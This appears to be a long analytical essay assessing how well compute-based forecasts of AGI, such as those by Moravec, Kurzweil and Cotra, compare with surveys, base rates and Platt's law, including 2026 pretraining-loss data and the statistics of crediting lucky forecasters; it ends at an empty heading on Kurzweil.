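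Yudkowsky's defenders can point to a long pause in OpenAI's pretraining progress. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and nearly all of the company's progress came from later stages of training. But OpenAI may have failed to scale up, in which case the pause doesn't show that scaling stopped working. Yudkowsky's claim was also about a model the size of a brain, which nobody has trained. And today's models benefit from better data and many small refinements, so their success doesn't prove that the GPT design of 2020 would have kept improving without them.

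Yudkowsky's guess about mixture-of-experts models, which have many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each piece of text, was less accurate. Google had built such models by early 2021, and he did not expect them to be the next advance, but within a few years most leading developers of open models had adopted the design. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. The design saves compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses it as an example of a method that, like the transformer, helps more at larger scale. A compute-based forecast can count such a gain as algorithmic progress.

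Finally, Yudkowsky expected methods to change greatly if AI took decades. Only five years have passed, so this prediction is untested. If deep learning keeps producing results as quickly as Astral Codex Ten says it has, he will have been right about the date, but AGI will have come from the methods he doubted.

### Were reasoning models the change he had in mind?

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. To train a reasoning model, developers start with a model that has already learned to predict text and give it problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model tries each problem many times, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. It learns to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so a user can often get a better answer by paying for more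 compute.

The table compares four OpenAI models, using figures from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. The capability score is Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
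| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Similarly, the capability score rose from 130 to 140.5 across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet that had the same loss.

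Progress also sped up overall. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared reasoning models with the rest and found both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

Alexander thinks this was too small to count as the break Yudkowsky predicted. It affected something Cotra wasn't measuring, and he doubts it would show up on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. The LessWrong respondent who rejected Alexander's verdict thought it was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. Each GPT generation had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, only two and a half times GPT-4's 2 × 10^25. If the pattern had continued, GPT-5 would have used 40 times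 as much compute as it did.

That comparison depends partly on OpenAI's choice of names. GPT-4.5 came out before GPT-5 and used more compute, and Cotra forecast the size of the largest training run, not of a model called GPT-5. The table above gives the respondent a better argument. In it, o3 beat a model with better pretraining, so a forecaster who looked only at pretraining would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

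A commenter on the reply accepted that reasoning had provided about two years of progress almost for free, but argued that cost limits how much more it can provide. A developer pays once to train a better model but pays for longer reasoning with every question, and before long the answer costs more than hiring a person. The commenter also estimated that reinforcement learning is a thousand to a million times less efficient than pretraining. It still produced large gains because developers had hardly used it before.

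Such rapid growth has to be temporary. The reply quotes estimates that reinforcement learning typically used 1% to 10% as much compute as pretraining in early 2025, and that OpenAI had increased its reinforcement learning compute tenfold between o1 and o3. A developer starting at 1% can increase this compute a hundredfold before it matches pretraining. After that, it can't keep growing much faster than the developer's total training compute.

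At the 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Alexander used, a jump worth two years of progress is about two orders of magnitude. At the 2.3-fold yearly growth in Cotra's forecast, the same jump brings the date forward by nearly six years. Alexander is therefore right that the jump hardly matters if growth is fast, but it would have mattered a good deal in Cotra's model. It doesn't invalidate the method, though. Daniel Kokotajlo had suggested in 2021 that the model should allow for occasional breakthroughs, and this one is about the size such an allowance would cover.

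A lasting increase in the rate of progress would be more damaging, and people disagree about whether it has happened once or twice. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger who had questioned Cotra's hardware assumptions compared the leading companies separately and found that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If each company sped up only once, the cause may be that both started using reinforcement learning on a large scale, Anthropic later than OpenAI. METR instead attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI helping with research. The new rate should hold steady if the blogger's explanation is right, but it could keep rising if METR's is.

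Reasoning models also make runtime compute important again, as it was for Moravec and Kurzweil. Suppose the first system that can do most people's jobs has to reason for so long that it costs 100 times as much as a person. If the price of a fixed level of ability falls tenfold a year, the system will take another two years to become as cheap as a person. A forecast based on training compute gives the year when somebody can build the system, which may be well before employers would find it worth the price.

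### Why did pretraining loss fall so fast in 2026?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict a huge amount of text, and that progress in prediction is therefore the best guide to progress in AI. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) stressed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when Anthropic published its own figures two weeks later.

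Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The tester takes the probability it gave to "chocolate", calculates the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results over all the tokens in a text:

**loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct next token)**

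OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token. The loss was about 0.91 (40%) for GPT-4, 0.761 (47%) for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.732 (48%) for an unreleased model in November.

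Cotra, who now works at METR, and Denain (2026) plotted the loss of released models by date in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because the steeper line covers less than a year. 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

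Standard scaling laws suggest that the fall in loss should have slowed over time. They predict that each tenfold increase in effective compute cuts the reducible loss, the part a better model could still eliminate, by the same fraction. Suppose the reducible loss is 0.5 and each tenfold increase cuts it by a tenth. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.05, the second by 0.045 and the third by about 0.041, so steady growth in compute brings smaller and smaller improvements.

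For loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, effective compute must therefore grow at least 7.1 times as fast in orders of magnitude. If it had grown 1.5-fold a year before 2026, it would now have to grow about 18-fold a year. If it had grown threefold, it would now have to grow about 2,400-fold, which is hard to believe. This suggests at least part of the contrast comes from unusually slow progress before 2026.

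One such explanation, from a LessWrong user in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and caught up. It could then use the ideas and computing capacity it had built up in the meantime. Greg Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and Spud came out around the time of METR's breakpoint. On this view, the average since GPT-3.5 is a better guide than either of METR's trend lines. Loss fell by 0.23 over four years, or about 0.057 a year, which is 2.6 times METR's slower rate and about a third of its faster one.

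Anthropic's figures give this explanation some support. Its models' loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. Its best internal model reached 0.225 in November, so the pace had about doubled. Even that is probably an overestimate, because it compares a released model with an unreleased one. The two companies' losses aren't comparable because they test on different text, but only OpenAI's losses show a sevenfold acceleration.

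Better data could be another cause. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each combination of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs and training settings. Their experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP and fairly easy tests, so the proportions may differ for frontier models. OpenAI's test text was entirely its own code, so if the company trained its recent models on more code, loss on this test would fall faster than on ordinary writing.

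Some of the change may come from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. If the new system uses 10% fewer tokens for the same text, a model that predicts the text equally well has about 11% more loss per token. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the graph understates progress in 2024 and makes the later acceleration look bigger.

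Raschka wanted to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that graph, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. So the acceleration doesn't yet show that progress has broken from the compute trend.

It is also unclear how much a fall in loss improves a model's capabilities. METR found no similar acceleration in Epoch AI's capability index. METR's hypothesis for the difference, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that some models gain more than others from writing longer answers. A new model could be much better at predicting text but gain less from long reasoning, so its test scores would rise less than expected from its loss.

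Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This supports his argument that forecasters don't know how much compute AGI requires, and the same argument applies to loss. Pachocki reports that groundbreaking mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76, but this was observed after the fact. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, which is a guess.

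The next year should show which explanation of the acceleration is better. Starting from Astra's 0.761, a released model would reach 0.70 around April 2027 at METR's faster rate, or around the end of 2027 at the four-year average. The later date is more likely if OpenAI was only catching up.

### How far can progress depart from compute?

Anthropic has provided more direct evidence that AI can progress faster than training compute grows. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had already exceeded that amount in early 2025. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and said compute predicted the frontier's pace less well than outsiders expected.

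The statement covers most but not all Claude models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong user notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. But another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

A forecaster can still estimate such a model's effective compute, but the result depends almost entirely on the estimate of algorithmic progress, even when the exact size of the training run is known. If methods have improved threefold a year since 2020, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to one trained with about 7 × 10^28 FLOP using 2020 methods. If they have improved tenfold a year, the equivalent is 10^32 FLOP. The first figure is far below Cotra's short-horizon anchor of 10^31 FLOP, and the second is well above it.

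How much this matters depends on the share of progress that comes from methods. Suppose a forecaster predicts a ten-year wait and is exactly right about compute. The table shows the actual wait if methods improved twice as fast as expected, measured in orders of magnitude, or stopped improving.

| Share of expected growth from methods | Wait if methods improve twice as fast | Wait if methods stop improving |
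|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.3 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 6.7 years | 20 years |
| 80% | 5.6 years | 50 years |

If methods account for 20% of progress, a good compute forecast will be off by no more than about two and a half years, whatever happens to methods. At 80%, almost any date remains possible. Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress implies a share of 59%, at which the wait for AGI could be anywhere from 6 to 24 years. A compute-based model can still help show that AGI could come soon and estimate the effect of a slowdown in spending, but it can't support a precise date unless the forecaster also has good evidence about methods.

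A forecast based on the largest training run will fail sooner than one based on all the compute a company uses. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP to train any model, but he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. Forecasters who still want to rely on compute should therefore track total research compute, though companies rarely publish it.

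## Did other ways of forecasting AI do any better?

If AGI arrives by the mid-2030s, Moravec's 1988 forecast and Kurzweil's 1999 forecast will have been closer than most later expert surveys, but the surveys will have been closer if it arrives around 2050. The record is clearer over shorter periods, where most groups of forecasters have recently expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Paul Christiano called comparing a method with its alternatives "the ante" for any claim that it has failed historically. He had the impression that forecasts like Moravec's had done fairly well compared with the alternatives, though he said evidence could easily change his mind. Oliver Habryka replied that criticism can be useful even if the critic offers no full method, because good forecasters often can't easily explain theirs. Christiano accepted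 that, but still thought "never works" was an overstatement without evidence about whether the method had worked.

### Do forecasts always say thirty years?

Yudkowsky did offer one comparison, Platt's law, which is an observation Charles Platt made in the 1980s about thirty-year forecasts. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge cited it in a 1993 speech in which he himself predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Yudkowsky suspects that Vinge chose the number as a joke at his own expense, since he also gave a more serious range of 2005 to 2030 in the speech. The thirty years ran out in 2023 without superhuman intelligence, but the range has not yet ended.

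The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, commissioned a collection of public predictions that can be used to test the law. AI Impacts later removed duplicates, survey results and statements that weren't about general AI, which left 65 predictions. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median wait was 30 years, exactly Platt's figure. Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar waits. If forecasters had kept to the same date, the waits would have shortened as it approached. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which left little time for a trend to show, and all six from before 1980 had waits of less than 30 years.

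Matthew Barnett compared the data with Platt's law and thought the law held up well for something half in jest. Karnofsky disagreed, expecting a trend line through the data to differ from the law and to put AI more than thirty years after 2020. Barnett then ran an ordinary regression, which supported Karnofsky. Because a few very distant dates can distort such a regression, Barnett also dropped all predictions of dates after 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary. The remaining predictions fitted the law fairly well and put AI a median of 25 years away.

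However, the cutoff favours the law. It allows somebody writing in 1960 to predict a wait of up to 140 years, but somebody writing in 2010 only 90. Dropping the later dates therefore shortens the recent waits most, and those waits had pulled the trend line above thirty years.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used an earlier version of the same collection, with 95 dated predictions. Of these, 34 were 16 to 25 years away, more than in any other part of the range. This is compatible with a median of 30, because some predictions were very distant. The paper found little support for another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

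Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, not who had made it. Moravec and Kurzweil therefore each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Katja Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

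Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by field. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 47% among futurists. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so this difference doesn't show that AGI researchers are better forecasters.

Platt's law thus describes the typical forecast fairly well but individual forecasts poorly. Karnofsky pointed out that his own median was forty years away, while several people who had used Cotra's analysis had medians of fifteen years or less. Her method therefore doesn't commit its users to a forecast of thirty years. He thought it would be fairer to make the milder complaint that her date fell in the same respectable range of "a few decades" that forecasters had long been giving. He answered that "a few decades" was a good prediction if AGI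 arrives around when he or Yudkowsky expected.

That defends the forecasts, but it also makes them less impressive. If AGI arrives in 2030, somebody who always said "thirty years" was exactly right in 2000 and only ten years off in 1990 and 2010, without calculating anything. Platt's law would also have given Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of 2029. But Kurzweil kept his date, whereas in 2020 the law would have given 2050.

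### What did surveys of researchers predict?

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists surveys going back to 1972, when the median answer from 67 computer scientists and AI researchers was 50 years, or 2022. Later surveys often gave later dates. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, the median answer was more than 50 years away. Small surveys at specialist conferences between 2009 and 2012 gave dates of 2040 or 2050. Surveys have generally given dates about a decade later than the public predictions of similar people, perhaps because people who volunteer a prediction tend to have something exciting to say.

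In larger surveys, AI researchers then estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 their combined estimate was a 50% chance by about 2061. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The date moved about one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier by 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Despite their inside knowledge of the field, the researchers had given almost no sign of expecting such an advance before it was public.

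The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey, the date for an even chance that machines could fully automate every occupation was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. It is hard to see why a machine that does every task better and more cheaply would need so much longer to do every job. AI Impacts (2015) also notes that people give earlier dates when asked for the year in which AI becomes 50% likely than when asked how likely it is by a given year.

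Armstrong and Sotala gave a good explanation of why experts would struggle to predict AGI. People become good at judgments they make repeatedly and get quick feedback on, and nobody has ever had feedback on a prediction of AGI. Armstrong and Sotala also noted that simple models often outperform the experts who designed them. This favours calculations like Cotra's, though a model also needs data to check it against.

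The LEAP panel's median date of 2050, from the spring of 2026, assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On the same assumption, the chance of agreement by 2039 is 25%. Allowing for the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100 lowers the chance by 2050 from 50% to about 40% and moves the overall median to roughly 2057.

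In the summer of 2025, the same panel had rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Nine months later, the average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Both groups were adjusting their ratings in the direction of recent events, but slowly.

### Superforecasters, tournaments and markets

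The panel's short-range forecasts are easier to check. In April 2026, the best model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed. The benchmark extrapolation that Naam examined put the figure at 26.7 hours by September. If the extrapolation is right, AI took about five months to pass the eight-hour mark, which the median expert expected in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028.

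Todd found the same pattern over eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd calculates that a reader would have done well to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to eighteen. These leaders have an interest in promising fast progress, so their success in a fast period doesn't mean they would notice a slowdown.

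Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined forecasts of that year's milestones from 421 people, whose median was mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and as a group they already expected human-level AI very soon. They had signed up mainly through a newsletter and social media, so they weren't a cross-section of the field. Cotra came third, so a general lack of forecasting skill can't explain the date she gave in 2020, though skill at predicting next year's benchmarks may be a poor guide to skill at predicting dates thirty years away.

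The superforecasters in Hadshar's 2022 data also predicted some of the same quantities as Cotra. Cotra's growth rates for compute per dollar and for spending were both too low, but they were closer than the superforecasters' rates, even though the superforecasters had two more years of data. The superforecasters expected faster growth than Cotra did only for algorithmic progress, where she made her largest error.

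Unlike surveys, prediction markets and platforms such as Metaculus, which combines many people's forecasts, reward accuracy. But AI Impacts points out that a market can't pay anyone for correctly predicting an event that prevents the payout. Some forecasters think human-level AI could be such an event, because it could cause human extinction. A trader who expects AGI in thirty years also has to wait thirty years to be paid. These platforms are therefore better suited to predicting next year's benchmark results than the dates Moravec and Cotra were trying to predict.

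### Forecasts that ignored computing power

John McCarthy, as Moravec recalled, thought AI lacked theory, not computing power. Armstrong and Sotala similarly distinguished progress by "grind", which people can predict fairly well, from progress by insight, which they can't. They thought that Moore's law arguments work only if the forecaster shows that AGI needs no new insights, and that forecasters often skip this step.

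McCarthy's view is a good objection to a precise date, but it offers no alternative date. Someone who held it in 1980 had no more reason to expect AI in 2020 than in 1985. They also had no reason to expect progress to speed up once researchers had far more computing power, which is roughly what happened.

Open Philanthropy tried a different approach, estimating the chance of AGI from general base rates. The idea is to ask how often efforts of this kind succeed, given how long people have already tried. A very simple version, much cruder than Open Philanthropy's, treats each year since the founding conference of AI in 1956 as one failed attempt. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, then gives:

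**chance of no AGI in the next m years = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)**

Here n is the number of failed years so far. In 2020 n was 64, so the chance of no AGI falls to one half after another 65 years, in 2085. Applied in 1988, the same rule gives 2021, and applied in 1999 it gives 2043. The predicted date moves two years later for every year that passes, because the rule depends only on the number of failed years, not on progress. That makes it a sensible starting point for somebody who knows nothing about AI, but its forecasts get worse as AGI approaches. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalled that Open Philanthropy's own base-rate estimate also had a much later median than Cotra's.

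Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast of 2020 did badly, as did his forecast of a nanotechnology war before 2015. He gave no probabilities, and says almost nobody did at the time. Christiano thought Moravec's 1988 position was more reasonable than Yudkowsky's a decade later. But Yudkowsky lists his 2020 forecast among the failures of biology-inspired forecasting, so its failure isn't clear evidence in favour of forecasts based on computing power.

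His later policy of declining to name a year gives no date that could turn out wrong, but it is less useful to people who have to make long plans. Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a distribution over dates matters for decisions such as whether to go to graduate school or which research project to start, and people who refuse to state one still act on some guess.

Forecasters can also plan for a different date from the one they forecast. Karnofsky's median was 2060, but he wrote that he often acted as though AI was ten to fifteen years away, partly because he thought he could have more influence if it came that soon. Those planning dates, in the 2030s, now look more plausible than his median.

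### How impressive was Moravec's forecast?

Karnofsky thought Moravec's forecast was impressive for a prediction made decades ahead about a technology with no roadmap and abilities far beyond anything that existed. He accepted Yudkowsky's reading that Moravec had predicted AI between 2010 and 2020, and he himself expected transformative AI only around 2060. He still thought a forecast that was forty years or more too early was good compared with what most people believed, which was that human-level AI was nowhere close and they could ignore it. If AGI arrived between 2025 and 2040, he thought the forecast would look extremely good.

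The defence is stronger with Moravec's actual date of 2028, which meant a wait of 40 years. The true wait will be 42 years if AGI arrives in 2030 and 72 years if it arrives in 2060.

| Forecast | Basis | Date | If AGI arrives in 2030 | If AGI arrives in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 1972 | Survey | 2022 | 8 years early | 28 years early |
| Moravec, 1978 | Computing power | 1988 | 42 years early | 62 years early |
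| Moravec, 1988 | Computing power | 2028 | 2 years early | 22 years early |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Computing power | 2029 | 1 year early | 21 years early |
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Judgment | 2020 | 10 years early | 30 years early |
| Anniversary conference, 2006 | Survey | After 2056 | Over 26 years late | Over 6 years late |
| AGI conference, 2009 | Survey | 2040 | 10 years late | 10 years early |
| Cotra, 2020 | Computing power | 2050 | 20 years late | Correct |
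| AI researchers, 2022 | Survey | 2060 | 30 years late | 10 years late |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Survey | 2047 | 17 years late | 3 years early |

The surveys of 2022 and 2023 used a stricter target than Moravec did, which partly explains why their dates were later. A fair comparison should also count Moravec's failed forecast of 1978.

Even if AGI arrives in 2030, the success of Moravec's 1988 forecast would be only weak evidence for forecasting from computing power, because other methods available that year gave similar dates. The 1972 survey gave 2022, the simple base-rate rule 2021 and Platt's law 2018. The dates diverged later. By the early 2020s, the median in surveys of researchers was 2060 and the base-rate rule gave a date in the 2080s, while Kurzweil still predicted 2029 and Legg 2028. Cotra, who made the most careful calculation, got a date closer to the surveys' median than to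 Kurzweil's and Legg's predictions.

The commenter who recalled the base-rate estimate called Cotra's approach "the worst form of timelines prediction, except all those other approaches" that people had tried. Another participant asked whether it would still be a mistake to rely heavily on an argument that was the best available but "kind of crazy" in absolute terms. A theory can be worked out in more detail than its rivals and still be unlikely. Adam Shimi had made the same point in 2021 in defence of Yudkowsky, writing that being the next best thing doesn't make a method any good.

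A forecaster might give a compute model a 10% chance of describing AI progress correctly and each of its rivals 2%. The model would then be five times as credible as any rival, but it should still get only a tenth of the weight in the forecast. The defender replied that a weak argument can justify a large change of mind in someone who starts with only vague opinions, and that Cotra's model was more informative than asking oneself how close AGI feels. He rated the chance that it was a generally good framework as "medium", well above the 10% in this example.

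He also suggested a way to test whether that confidence is justified. Cotra's use of the brain assumes that human engineering falls short of nature by a similar factor across fields. Researchers could compare more kinds of devices with their natural counterparts, then repeat the comparison for devices from 1950 and 2000. If the factor varied widely between fields in any of those years, the brain would be a poor guide to how much computing power AGI needs, even if the other methods had done badly.

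## How much credit does a forecaster deserve for a date that comes true?

A date that comes true is modest evidence of skill if people had picked out the forecaster beforehand, and almost no evidence if they noticed the forecaster only because of the date. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg are getting credit before their dates of 2028 and 2029 have arrived, because those dates match what many people in AI now expect. Legg has the strongest case, mainly because he acted on his forecast when most researchers dismissed it.

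### Fifty guesses and one event

Suppose fifty people each pick a year at random from the same seventy-year period, and a guess counts as a hit if it falls within three years of the event. Seven of the seventy years count as hits, so each person has a 10% chance. The chance that all fifty miss is 0.9^50, or about half a percent. On average five people will hit, and any of them could claim to have a method even though they guessed at random.

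Now suppose that a skilled forecaster has a 30% chance of a hit. Bayes' rule shows how much a hit should change our minds:

**odds of skill after a hit = odds of skill before × (chance of a hit with skill / chance of a hit by luck)**

The ratio in brackets is 0.3/0.1, or three. If we pick a forecaster in advance and think there is a 20% chance that she has skill, the odds that she has it are 1 to 4 before the event and 3 to 4 after a hit. The probability of skill more than doubles, to 43%, but is still below 50%.

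If somebody instead waits for the event and then shows us a forecaster who got it right, we learn only that someone in the group was right. That was nearly certain with or without skill, so the ratio falls almost to one. The table applies the same reasoning to a forecasting method, assuming that everyone who uses it has a 30% chance of being right if the method works and a 10% chance if it doesn't.

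| What we learn | Chance if the method works | Chance if it is luck | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user we named in advance hits | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| At least one of ten users hits | 97% | 65% | 1.5 |
| At least one of fifty users hits | Almost 100% | 99.5% | 1.005 |
| One of ten users hits and nine miss | 12% | 39% | 0.31 |

One hit and nine misses favour luck by about three to one. A reader who hears only about the hit would conclude the opposite. For forecasts based on computing power, the misses include Moravec's own dates of 1988 and 2000, and Cotra's 2050 will also be a miss if AGI arrives by the mid-2030s.

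### How the famous forecasters were picked

In a 2011 interview, Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. The interviewer asked other researchers the same question, with small changes in wording. These are seven of the answers.

| Researcher | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Loosemore | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Monica Anderson | 2020 | 2026 | 2034 |
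| Shane Legg | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Eray Ozkural | 2025 | 2030 | 2045 |
| Laurent Orseau | 2017 | 2032 | 2100 |
| Michael Littman | 2050 | 2062 | 2112 |
| Kevin Korb | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 |

For every year from 2017 to 2035, at least one of these seven people had a median forecast for AGI within three years of that year. If AGI had arrived in 2020, Loosemore would have the reputation for foresight.

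Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after OpenAI released GPT-3, is the best-known text crediting the early forecasters. Branwen wrote that only "a few diehard connectionists", people who had believed in neural networks when hardly anyone else did, had foreseen the rise of deep learning, and named Moravec, Legg, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Branwen thought the progress was easy to predict "if you listened to the right people".

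But Branwen drew up that list after seeing GPT-3. In 2004 Branwen had thought that such arguments smacked of numerology. Branwen admits the mistake in the essay, and writes that nobody, as far as Branwen knew, had predicted in numbers that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did. The people on the list therefore deserve credit for a general direction, which is easier to get right than a date. Branwen also took Moravec's forecast to cover the fifty years from 1998, which left 28 years to go, and a forecast with that much time left is hard to prove wrong early.

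Journalists mostly chose which forecasters to cover for reasons other than their accuracy. Fortune (2025) mentions Legg's median of 2028 in a story about a safety paper he co-wrote at Google DeepMind, and TIME profiled him in 2023 as a co-founder of DeepMind. This reduces selection bias but doesn't remove it, because if AI had stagnated, DeepMind would matter less and few reporters would ask its co-founder for a date. Fame also biases selection in scholarly work. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used Kurzweil's predictions as one of five case studies, and predictions that nobody remembered had no chance of being included.

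### Spare dates, shared curves and lucky errors

A forecaster who has given several dates can be judged on the best one. Moravec's dates were roughly 1988, 2000, 2028 and 2040. Allowing three years either side of each covers 28 years, or 40% of a seventy-year period. Even if a skilled forecaster were certain to get one of four such dates right, a hit would be only 2.5 times as likely with skill as with luck.

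Critics can just as easily pick the date that makes a forecast look worst. AGIRecord's *Shane Legg*, a page on an anonymous website that collects failed predictions, lists Legg's forecast under 2018 and marks it wrong. Legg had given only a 10% chance of AGI by then. If his probabilities were sound, AGI should fail to arrive by such a date nine times out of ten.

Scoring the whole forecast avoids both tricks. In 2009 Legg gave a 90% probability to AGI arriving in the 19 years from 2018 to 2036, or 4.7% a year on average. Someone who spread their probability evenly over seventy years would give each year 1.4%. If AGI arrives within Legg's range, that favours him over the even spread by about 3.3 to one, whichever of his dates people quote.

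Agreement between forecasters is also weaker evidence when their forecasts share a source. Legg made his prediction after reading Kurzweil, and both Kurzweil and Moravec extrapolated the falling price of computing. Three independent hits, each worth three to one, would together be worth 27 to one, but if all three dates came from one price curve, they would still be worth only three to one.

Errors that cancel are harder to spot. In 1988 Moravec expected AI at about the time when a $1,000 computer could perform 10^13 operations per second. He left out the computation needed for training, and he didn't expect anyone to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model. Training GPT-4.5 required about 10^26 FLOP, which would take one of Moravec's computers more than 300,000 years. But the training run cost perhaps $400 million, enough to buy 400,000 of those computers, which together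 would finish in about ten months.

The two omissions almost exactly offset each other, and nobody in 1988 could have known that they would. GPT-4.5 wasn't AGI, so this doesn't show that Moravec's date is right, but it does show how his date could look sensible today for reasons that played no part in his calculation. Carl Shulman has defended Moravec on this point, arguing that Moravec expected AGI to need far more compute than a single human lifetime's worth, and meant that human-level computing had to be cheap enough for researchers to experiment with. That makes omitting training less naive, but Moravec didn't estimate how much experimenting researchers would need to do.

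Loose definitions make a hit easier. If people can reasonably disagree by ten years about when AGI arrived, a guess anywhere in a 17-year window is within three years of an acceptable date, which gives a random guess a 24% chance of a hit instead of 10%. Legg's "minimal" and "full" AGI are three to six years apart, so his forecast has some of this leeway. In an undated interview on a fan wiki, Fandom's *Scenario*, he expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened". This caveat was a shrewd guess about the arguments of 2026, but it also made the forecast very hard to refute.

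### How accurate was Kurzweil?

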